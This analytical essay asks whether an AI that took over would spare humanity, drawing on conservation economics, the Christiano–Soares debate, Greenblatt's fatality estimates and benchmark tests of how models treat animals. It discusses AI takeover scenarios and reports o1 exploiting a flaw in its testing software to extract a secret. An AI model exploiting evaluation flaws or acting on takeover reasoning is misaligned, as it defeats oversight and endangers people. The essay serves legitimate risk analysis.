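The government also tended to spend more on a species when officials judged that protecting it conflicted with economic development. This could be a sign of generosity, since people are spending more where protection requires them to give up more. It could equally mean that agencies spend money on the animals so that a dam or a housing estate can go ahead. We can't tell which from the spending figures.

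### The Noah's Ark problem

*The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998) gives a consistent way to choose which species to protect on a limited budget. In the paper's analogy, Noah knows a flood is coming, and his ark is too small for every species. The size of the ark stands for the conservation budget. Taking a species aboard raises its chance of survival but does not guarantee it.

Weitzman treats each species as a library. Some of its books (genes) exist nowhere else, and related species hold copies of the others. Noah wants to preserve as many different books as possible, as well as any species that are valuable for other reasons. His best policy is roughly to rank the species by this formula and board them from the top:

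R = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C

Here D is how distinctive the species is, and U is its direct value to people, such as its usefulness or beauty. ΔP is how much taking it aboard would raise its chance of survival, and C is what that would cost. A dull but distinctive toad that is cheap to save can therefore outrank a magnificent eagle.

*Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), an economist's tribute on Marginal Revolution, illustrates a surprising consequence of the formula. Suppose two related species have survival chances of 99% and 1%, and the same money could raise either chance by one percentage point. Under Weitzman's model, the money should go to the safer species, although most people would help the one in danger.

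The reason is that the two species share some books, which survive if either species does. At the start, the chance that at least one species survives is 99.01%. Making the safe species certain to survive raises this to 100%. Raising the endangered species' chance of survival from 1% to 2% raises it only to 99.02%. Either change helps the unique books of the species it protects by the same amount, so if the two species are otherwise equally valuable, the safe one is the better investment.

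The best policy in Weitzman's model is also "extreme", giving some species the greatest possible protection and the others the least, instead of spreading the budget thinly. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, and a larger budget would leave fewer species behind. But a protector who follows this rule on a tight budget abandons many species completely.

In the United States, the Fish and Wildlife Service ranks species first by how threatened they are, then by their chance of recovery, and only then by their distinctiveness. The ranking ignores cost, and it favours the most endangered species, which is the opposite of what Weitzman recommends in the example. Spending doesn't closely follow even this ranking. Moore and colleagues found no sign that evolutionarily distinctive species were more likely to get legal protection.

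It is harder to show that these decisions are irrational, because U can include almost anything. If Americans love eagles enough, saving eagles is the right choice under the formula. In *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998), Metrick and Weitzman called the "fuzziness" of the goal the core issue. People haven't decided whether they are protecting genes, beauty, fish stocks or the animals themselves.

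An AI that applied Weitzman's rule would probably rank humans high, since they are unlike anything else on Earth and protecting them might cost a rich AI very little. But the rule gives weight to the information a species carries, and a small breeding population would preserve most of that. Perhaps a good set of genetic and cultural records would too. Musk's argument that destroying humanity would destroy irreplaceable information has the same weakness, because an AI could keep the information without keeping many of the people.

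### Wealth and damage

If people protect more nature as they grow richer, a vastly richer AI might protect more still. Economists call the supposed pattern in people an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. In the environmental version, a poor country cuts down its forests and pollutes its rivers while it industrialises, then repairs some of the damage once its people can afford to.

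Some evidence supports this. Richer countries spend more on preventing extinctions, as Moore and colleagues note, and forest has spread back over abandoned farmland in much of Europe. Private investment in oil and gas fell by 48% between 2020 and 2023, according to UNEP. Marine mammals have started to recover, though partly because people no longer needed whales for lamp oil.

The case is stronger for forests than for biodiversity. Trees can grow back, but extinct species can't return, so the downward part of the curve means only that species are lost more slowly. Rich countries may also be losing fewer large animals now because they killed so many earlier. The world has become many times richer since the 1850s, yet the total mass of wild mammals has fallen by about 70%.

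Trade makes rich countries' conservation records look better than they are. Growing coffee, cocoa, soy and palm oil is among the main causes of deforestation worldwide, and people in rich countries buy a lot of these products. A country can let its own forests return while its imports cause clearing abroad, so its national statistics can improve even if the total damage has not fallen.

Shoppers could pay more for crops grown with less environmental damage, but many don't. The Rainforest Alliance certifies crops from farms that meet its environmental standards. In 2023, farmers sold 39% of the certified coffee and 43% of the certified cocoa as ordinary crops because too few buyers wanted the certified kind. Coffee and chocolate are small purchases for most people in rich countries, so poverty can't be the main explanation.

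Forests have returned in some places partly because people care more about nature, but also because farmers learned to grow more food on less land. People can only eat so much, so some fields were no longer worth ploughing. An AI's growing wealth would free land for humans in a similar way only if its demand for land and energy eventually levelled off. That would not happen if it could always use another power station or data centre.

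## Whether AI would have a motive to spare humans

A rich AI could spare humans using a small fraction of its resources, but it would still need a reason to do so, and people's reasons for sparing animals might not apply to an AI. Because nobody can examine the motives of a system that doesn't exist yet, the debate relies on the example of how humans treat animals, on reasoning about how training shapes a mind, and recently on a few experiments with current models.

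### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the most careful case that AI might spare humans out of a small amount of kindness. He made it in an online debate with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects misaligned AI to kill everyone. Christiano argued that nobody can be nearly certain AI will care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms, though he did not claim that it will treat them well.

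He measures kindness as the fraction of its resources that a mind would spend on giving existing weak agents what they want. He sets aside AIs that would want to hurt people and considers only kindness that takes trivial effort.

Christiano argued that humans pass this test. He said people care a little about cows getting what they want, not just about how cows look, and kill them only to serve some other goal. He thought humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weak agents. Government spending on biodiversity, at hundreds of parts per million, fits that guess, although funding a national park isn't quite the same as giving deer what they want.

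Humans are also the only highly capable minds that anyone has observed. One case is thin evidence, but it would be worthless only if people had picked the trait to predict because humans have it. Predicting that AI will love art because humans do would make that mistake. Asking whether AI would spare humans avoids it, because any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it, whatever the species was like.

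Christiano also argues that almost nothing selects against a very weak preference for kindness. An animal that gave a tenth of its food to strangers would leave fewer offspring, so evolution would tend to remove the habit, but giving away a trillionth would make no difference. Machine-learning training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour scores well, and a preference that weak would hardly ever change the score. Whether a mind has such a preference therefore depends mostly on accidents of how it formed, and a mind with many jumbled preferences is more likely to have a kind one.

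Training might even favour kindness. Developers train models to imitate human writing and reward them for behaving in ways people like, whereas human evolution involved no deliberate effort to produce kindness. Christiano concluded that it is unreasonable to be 90% sure that AI will devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only example we have, and the only support for such confidence is guesswork about how minds develop.

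The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A trillionth of that is 380 trillion watts, roughly twenty times as much power as humanity uses now. An AI that controlled a whole star could therefore keep everyone alive even if its preference for doing so were far too weak for anyone to detect in a laboratory.

Christiano conceded that a model will eventually lose its kindness if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap. He accepted the argument that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were much less capable and did not optimise people for long once they were clever, whereas developers keep training their models as the models get smarter.

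He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly through rapid industrialisation and conflict, and said that humanity should strongly avoid a takeover. He disagrees with MIRI about whether death after a takeover is nearly certain or about as likely as not.

### Soares's reply

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans care about weak agents in this way. He called the trait "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" brought in too many warm associations.

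For example, he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish as they are now, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to rise above their present state and learn the meaning of friendship. A low price therefore protects the weak party only if the strong party can't find something it likes better for the same money.

The conservation record partly supports him. Wardens cull deer to protect a forest, and few of them would say that culling gives the deer what they want. Another participant in the debate said he loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, yet wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

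Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list ways an AI could care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still ruin them. It could grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It could decide that all living things count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. They use these examples to illustrate how many kinds of caring there are, not to predict what an AI would do.

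A stronger creature can also fail a weaker one by taking its wishes literally. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts. In one of his stories, a disease spreads that the humans could have contained if they had spent some time learning about the world. An AI that served people only in terms they already understood could fail them in the same way.

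Christiano thought Soares was making a common behavior sound rare, since most people who find that their help is unwelcome try something else. He asked Soares to imagine humans about to meet a weaker species that could talk and that the humans had no reason to kill. Some members of the species fear that the humans will murder them, and others fear that human "help" will be just as bad. Christiano said that, in practice, people who try to respect others' wishes also tend to respect their independence, and don't need a complete theory of what the others would want if they were wiser.

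He seems right about people who are trying to be kind. But powerful nations often did not ask the weaker peoples they met what they wanted, even though those peoples could have told them. Soares shifted a little during the exchange, towards thinking that an AI with stray preferences might keep people alive and alter them instead of killing them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, expected kindness to existing creatures to break down as a mind thinks harder about what it values. Someone who cares about rats today might conclude, after working out what it means for a rat to want something, that he really cares about some ideal of a rat. A far more intelligent AI would test its ideas much harder. Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what people themselves would come to value, and that most people would be sceptical of it. Another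 participant argued that a mind with any kindness in it would foresee where its reasoning was leading and avoid that outcome, which is plausible if it can see that far ahead.

### A little sunlight

Some people argue more simply that humans will be safe because the solar system is enormous and an AI would not need Earth. Yudkowsky answered them in September 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He supposed that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and asked what it would lose by leaving a gap to let daylight reach Earth.

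The answer follows from two distances. Earth blocks sunlight as a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.37 million metres. By the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere whose radius *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 149.6 billion metres. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who then had about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could spend that much on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to.

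Yudkowsky also argued that an AI would want all the sunlight because companies train their systems to be persistent. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the target computer failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing software, used it to start a new copy of the target and had that copy print the secret it was meant to find. Yudkowsky said that companies want systems that can cure cancer, and that an easygoing system won't manage it. This explains why AI would be tenacious, but a tenacious system need not have unlimited wants. The o1 model went to great lengths to get the secret, but nothing in the account suggests that it then wanted more secrets.

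Readers objected to the choice of Arnault because he does give money away. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the essay, one reader estimated his gifts at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Anyone who expected him, because of his wealth, to give something to the less fortunate would have been right.

Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Yudkowsky pointed out that if Arnault spent $77 apiece on random things, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy. One commenter imagined people begging an advanced model to spare them the Earth. The model replies that all the earlier models would then want a planet too, and asks why humans have a better claim.

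Another commenter thought the comparison left out the important fact that humans already have the sunlight. In his version, you found a company that makes $77 a year. Arnault takes it over against your will and builds it into a business that makes $170 billion a year, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree.

Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against the claim he was attacking, since size alone gives an AI no reason to spare anyone. He said this was all he meant to show. His argument is much weaker against Christiano, who had offered a reason why an AI might care about existing weak agents in particular. There are billions of other uses for the same sunlight, but very few kinds of weak agent already living on the planet where people built the AI. The pension story illustrates this difference, though it relies on a sense of fairness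 that Arnault presumably has and an AI might not.

### The anthill

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would leave humans the energy they need only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which an AI that could harvest stars would barely miss. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to feeding ants. The sugar it would take to keep the nearest anthill well fed is also negligible to you, and you almost certainly don't provide it.

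The same page correctly gives Earth's share of sunlight as one part in 2.2 billion, but the percentage printed beside it, 0.0000045%, is a hundred times too high. It should be 0.000000045%.

The 800 gigawatts is only the energy people's bodies use. Crops turn perhaps 1% of sunlight into food, so growing everyone's food would take around a hundred times as much power in sunlight. That is still only about one two-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

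Most anthills survive because people leave them alone, but an AI building a Dyson sphere could not spare Earth just by ignoring it. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than Earth, so a gap in them would not naturally stay in line with the planet. The collectors would also give off heat that could overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could probably solve both problems, but it would need a motive to do so.

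Earth's sunlight is about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, so an AI willing to give up one trillionth of that output would not leave the planet lit. It might still support people in artificial habitats or keep them as digital copies. An AI willing to give up a billionth would give up about twice the sunlight Earth receives. Christiano similarly said that with a billionth of kindness, he didn't think humans had to die at all.

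### Usefulness

People protect some of nature because they depend on it. *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, considers whether an AI would have similar reasons. An AI might fight pollution to keep its human workers healthy, limit climate change to protect its buildings, or search wild species for useful chemicals.

Concern for human workers would disappear once AI could do nearly all work better than people, just as Butler's machines would stop needing stokers. A wish to protect buildings would remain, but a climate that suits buildings need not suit people, since machines don't breathe and both oxygen and damp corrode metal. Until factories, mines and power stations can run without people, an AI would have a strong practical reason to keep a good many humans alive. After that, it would not depend on humans the way humans depend on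 ecosystems.

The essay's more original suggestion is that an AI might preserve ecosystems for their data. Oil became much more valuable once people had engines to burn it in, and the essay argues that data likewise becomes more valuable to a mind that can do more with it. To an AI, the chemistry and complex interactions in a jungle or a coral reef would be an immense database, which it might preserve even without an immediate use, in case one turned up later. The argument is attractive because it assumes only that more knowledge would help the AI achieve its aims, whatever they are.

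People clear rainforests even though they know the forests contain undiscovered chemicals, because the land is worth more to them as pasture. An AI would also compare the value of the information with the value of other uses of the land. And, as with the irreplaceable information that Musk wants to protect, it could keep records instead of the living original.

Some writers have put the argument directly to future AIs. *Epistle to the Successor* asks them to spare humanity and the ecological conditions it needs, using reasons meant to appeal to an AI's own interests. Its author hopes the letter will end up in training data but admits that this is probably quixotic. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a mock letter taking the other side, responds to an earlier plea. That plea argued that an AI might destroy humanity and later find a use for it, when recreating people would take more resources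 than keeping them would have. The mock letter replies that nobody has calculated this, and that an AI which wanted some humans in reserve would need far fewer than the present number.

### Curiosity

Musk hopes that an AI built to understand the universe would find people interesting. But he has also said that a computer talking to a human would get impatient and that "it will be like talking to a tree" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, 2024).

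Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be curious in the human sense. People explore partly because they enjoy finding things out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that a mind could instead decide what to explore by estimating how useful the information is likely to be. If you heard a strange squawking in your bathroom, you would look because you were curious, but an AI could look because it had learned that odd noises often turn out to matter. It would investigate just as much without valuing discovery for its own sake.

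An AI that studied people purely for information would stop once it expected to learn nothing more that it could use. It would then have no more reason to keep them than a chemist has to keep a sample after analysing it. A person who loves birds, by contrast, goes on watching robins for fifty years, long after it serves any practical purpose.

Curiosity could be a more lasting motive if an AI valued it for its own sake, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to want something like that. But in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that an AI that wanted interesting minds to study could build some, and that for almost any set of tastes the most interesting possible mind would not be human. Patel made much the same argument to Musk. Human curiosity about animals has been erratic for a similar reason, as people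 study a few species intensely but have never described most beetle species.

### Empathy

Empathy seems the most likely of the human motives to carry over to AI, because developers are in effect copying it. They train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which contains a great deal of concern for the weak, and then train them further to be considerate.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If AIs are trained on human data*, from If Anyone Builds It, that learning what people mean by "kindness" is different from being moved by it. A model has to learn facts about the word to predict text. They argue that a tangle of internal machinery drives its behaviour, and they point to chatbots that have seemed to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic, even though those chatbots had presumably been trained on plenty of good advice on how to treat someone who is ill.

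*Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the human urge to preserve nature favours the panda over the giant earwig and is mixed up with people's other tastes. Few people would want to keep the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat animals alive, exactly as it is. Even if an AI picked up this urge, its wish to preserve humanity would be mixed up with its other preferences too, and it might want to change people to suit them.

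A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that if a trillionth of an AI's preferences could be kind because it had absorbed a bit of everything human, another trillionth could be a desire to enjoy power over others or watch enemies suffer. Christiano had set spite aside at the start, so his argument doesn't rule this out.

Copied empathy would suit humans better than it suits wildlife in one respect. Miralles and colleagues found that people feel most empathy for the species most closely related to them. An AI has no close relatives in that sense, but if it learned its sympathies from human writing, they would centre on humans. People would then be in the position that pandas, rather than earwigs, hold in human conservation. Researchers can test whether the sympathies that models learn rank humans first, at least in today's models.

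### How current models treat animals

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave language models a psychological questionnaire that measures speciesism, the tendency to value a being less because of its species. Every model except Llama 4 Maverick scored considerably below the human average.

The models answered differently when they had to choose between saving humans and saving animals. They favoured humans even more strongly than 224 American adults did, and far more strongly than 249 children aged five to nine. This is mildly good news for people, but it also shows that a model's general statements about animals are a poor guide to its choices.

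When choosing between a human and a chimpanzee with different mental abilities, nearly all the models consistently favoured the more capable one. If a future AI ranked beings that way, it would favour more capable AIs over humans.

Other researchers have tested what models do when acting for someone. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models work as travel agents in 13 situations. In each, a customer made a request without mentioning animals, and the model chose from six to eight options. When the customer asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, the options included a bullfight, which matched the request best, and harmless alternatives such as a flamenco show. Each model made 156 scored choices.

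None of the ten models tested did better than random choice, which would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 64.7%, and the other nine ranged from 19% to 40%. When the researchers told the models they worked for an ethical travel company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" its trips affected, every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points.

The low scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the customer's request. A model that did what the customer asked would have booked it. A human travel agent might well have done the same, though nobody has yet measured what human agents would choose.

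The differences between activities are more informative. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid an activity more often when welfare criticism made up a larger share of what people publish and search for about it (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 situations). The link is uncertain with so few situations, but it is what one would expect if models pick up their concern from human text. Models would then give little protection to animals that people seldom worry about in writing, but might give more to humans, since people write about human suffering all the time.

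### Paying to swerve

The closest thing to a direct test of small kindness is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game in which nine models drove tractors across a pasture to bring in corn. When an animal stood in the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could either drive over the animal without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which could damage the tractor, so the models were able to use the controls.

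In its first 30 shifts, each model was told that the crew would be scored partly on its morality, but not what counted as moral. It then played 30 more with that part of the instructions removed. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the model drove over the animal, for the eight models with usable results under both sets of instructions.

| Model | Told that morality counts | Not told |
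|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The right-hand column is the worrying one for Christiano's argument. In about a fifth of cases, swerving used no extra fuel. Models that drove over every animal presumably did so in those cases too, which is hard to reconcile with caring about animals even a trillionth as much as about corn.

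The left-hand column suggests that most of the models can recognise an animal's interests when prompted. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that morality counted, it reasoned that a pig is a living creature and worth 2 units of fuel. Without that instruction, it treated the pig as an obstacle that did the tractor no harm. When its step-by-step reasoning was switched off, it drove over 94.3% of animals even though it was told that morality counted.

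The amount of fuel needed to swerve affected the models' behavior less than their instructions did. When Brazilek and colleagues raised it from 1 unit to 8, the proportion of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17% to 38.7%, while GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at 8 units. But the effect of the moral instruction was easily weakened. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, which didn't mention animals, raised the proportion that Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%, and the proportion for Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 4% to 39%.

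All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. They killed boars more often than pigs. The researchers suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were property, which would mean that the animals with no owner did worst. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that spared the most animals, also swerved to avoid 99% of the hay bales, so its motives were mixed or at least indiscriminate.

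### From tractors to takeover

These experiments are weak evidence about advanced AI, in both directions. The pigs existed only in text, so a model that ran one over may reasonably have been treating the task as a game, although its instructions told it to act as though the shift were real. Researchers who want models to care more about animals ran both the travel and the farming studies. They scored the results automatically, which limits bias in the scoring but not in the choice of scenarios. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst as a tractor driver, so a model may not have a single level of kindness to measure.

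Today's models also treat humans differently from pigs. Developers train models to serve people, and a model that would run over an opossum for no gain may refuse to hurt a person whatever the gain. The experiments on animals show how a model treats weak beings that its developers have said little about, but they can't show whether a system that no longer answered to its developers would still treat humans specially.

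Some developers publish a description of the character they want their AI to have. Anthropic writes in its constitution for its Claude models that it "genuinely cares about Claude's well-being", in a passage quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement’s Uncertainty Principle*. It also compares its relationship with Claude to that of parents with a child, or of humans with animals they raise. For now, the stronger party is promising consideration to the machine. That is a decent precedent, but the constitution records what the company hopes for, and we can't infer from it how the machine would behave if the positions were reversed. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risk to non-human welfare among the systemic risks, according to Brazilek and colleagues, though it doesn't require any particular test.

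The models that showed mercy in the farming game did so because a person had written a line about morality into their instructions. After a takeover, nobody could write that line, and any mercy would have to come from the AI's own preferences. Current models have never had that kind of freedom. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who seem to have no ambition to rule the world. Nobody has ever offered them the chance, so the fact that they haven't taken it proves very little.

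## Whether a reserve would survive fast growth and competition

An AI with some motive to leave humans a share might later stop doing so, because the land and energy it spared would become more valuable for other uses as its economy grew. The resulting incentive to convert protected resources is called *development pressure*. For example, a hectare of remote forest is worth little to a rancher until somebody builds a road to it. Industry was behind most of the known cases in which governments withdrew protection. An economy run by advanced AI might grow many times faster than any that national parks have faced.

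### How long protection lasts

A simple model can illustrate the problem. Suppose a protector will give up at most W to keep a reserve, and W grows at a rate w. In its best other use the reserve would be worth V, which grows at a rate g. If V starts lower but grows faster, protection ends when V catches up with W, after this many years:

t = ln(W/V) ÷ (g − w)

Say the protector would at first give up a thousand times what the reserve is worth to anyone else. If V grows 5 percentage points a year faster than W, protection lasts about 138 years. If the gap is 100 points, it lasts about 7. (Growth compounds continuously here, so a gap of 100 points means that V gains on W by a factor of about 2.7 every year.)

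| W/V at the start | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 138 years | 35 years | 7 years |
| One million | 276 years | 69 years | 14 years |
| One billion | 414 years | 104 years | 21 years |

Extra generosity at the start helps surprisingly little. A protector willing to give up a million times the reserve's initial value keeps it only twice as long as one willing to give up a thousand times that value. So although sparing humans would use very little of an AI's resources, this doesn't settle how long the AI would go on sparing them.

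But protection never ends if W grows at least as fast as V, or if V levels off before it reaches W. Much of the debate about AI comes from people assuming different growth rates for V and W.

Christiano and others who think humans could well survive a takeover treat the AI's kindness as a fraction of everything it owns, so the share it set aside for humans would grow with its wealth. Soares expects the AI to set aside roughly nothing from the start, so there would never be a reserve to erode. People who worry about competition think an AI might want to set aside more as it grew richer but be unable to do so without falling behind its rivals. Human conservation gives the optimists some support, since governments have more than doubled the land they protect since 1990 while their economies grew.

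The model assumes smooth growth, so it understates the risk from sudden jumps in V. If V jumps in an emergency, protection can end at the first peak, even if V would soon have fallen back. The American government lifted the Rice's whale's main protection during a war. It can restore that protection afterward if any whales are left, but if an AI let everybody die during a short crisis, it could not undo the loss.

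### Industry and its side effects

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares described what happens when W is zero. He was answering people who supposed that an AI indifferent to humans would leave them alone and mine asteroids instead. He argued that such an AI would kill humans while pursuing its own projects.

His first reason is that living things contain energy. He wrote, from memory and without having checked the calculation for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun offers vastly more, but an indifferent AI would harvest the biosphere as well, so long as it got more energy out than it put in. Enclosing the Sun would also kill people, because Earth would freeze.

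Soares's second reason was that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thought an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them all forever while they tried to evade it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using little more energy than people's own bodies need.

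Soares also responded to the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He argued that people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Some horses remain because people enjoy having them around. He accepted that an AI would spare humans if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could build from their parts. But he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as aligning it completely.

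By Soares's own figure, burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, and an AI could do this only once. That gain is enough to tempt an AI with no reason to spare the biosphere, but even a slight reason could outweigh it. Christiano made this point in a comment on Soares's post, where he guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

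Sparing humanity would hinder an AI mainly by delaying it. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano considered this a more plausible way for people to die than the loss of sunlight. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. The delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expansion of the universe is gradually putting distant galaxies out of reach. But that process takes billions of years, so a month is much less than a billionth of the time available.

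Christiano wrote that humans would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for the whole species, on all sorts of goals. His examples included treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. He therefore thought an AI's tiny preferences for or against humans would matter more than the resources it could gain by killing them.

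Christiano gave even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he thought simple indifference was a less likely cause than three others. He thought the most likely was war between powerful AIs, in which each had to grow fast or seize resources to avoid losing. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people to win power, or an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as using Earth in particular as a data centre.

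Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead early. If he is right about this, the danger that Christiano rates highest mostly disappears, and the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about people.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put numbers on each step in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He described them as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. They are useful mainly because a reader who disagrees with one number can change it and see how the answer changes.

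Greenblatt first estimates what AIs would give up by keeping people physically alive while AI industry expands. He thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually control. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth or less, but Greenblatt counts copying people against their will as killing them.

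Next comes the motive. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%. They might care a little themselves, or somebody else, such as an alien civilisation they met later, might pay them for sparing humanity. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

He sees a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which would lead the AI to devote over a thousandth of its resources to people, and this slightly improves their odds of survival. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

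Apart from the danger from industry, Greenblatt gives a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. If expansion doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if AIs take over. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the expected death toll is roughly half of humanity.

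The answer depends heavily on the 85% estimate of the chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader of the notes accepted the basic argument but put that chance at only 10–15%, and the chance that AIs would care because of their training at 1%. Replacing 85% with 12% cuts the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70% to about 10%. No one has evidence to settle which figure is better, and experiments with current models have given mixed results.

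Greenblatt gives three conditions under which a small motive would fail. The first is impatience. An AI that values things much less the later they come may treat a month's delay as a large loss, even though it would lose almost nothing in the long run. If it discounted the future by 1% a month, waiting a month would lose it 1% of everything it valued, which is ten million times as large as a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

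The second condition is a race between AIs that can't coordinate. The third is neglect, in which an AI would slightly prefer people to live but never gets round to arranging it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small aims well when those aims are unrelated to their other work, because every task takes some attention. He thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely for AIs, which might be better able to handle small matters during a vast expansion.

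Neglect seems a more serious worry given the conservation record. Plenty of people would have paid a little to keep species that went extinct before anyone noticed they were in trouble. But an AI would almost certainly notice eight billion people, many of whom would be telling it what they wanted.

### Would a partial catastrophe be stable?

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, doubts that so many outcomes would fall in the middle, and expects an AI to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. In his overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, he gives a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and only an 8% chance of anything in between. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

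His main reason is that people would fight back if AI industry threatened to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest lived on only if the AI cared enough about humans to disable them gently, but too little to mind the deaths its factories caused.

Levin also argues that societies fail suddenly, because hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they collapse, and then deaths rise sharply. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that current AI systems often misbehave irrationally, so a future one might not carefully weigh sparing people against the galaxies it stood to lose.

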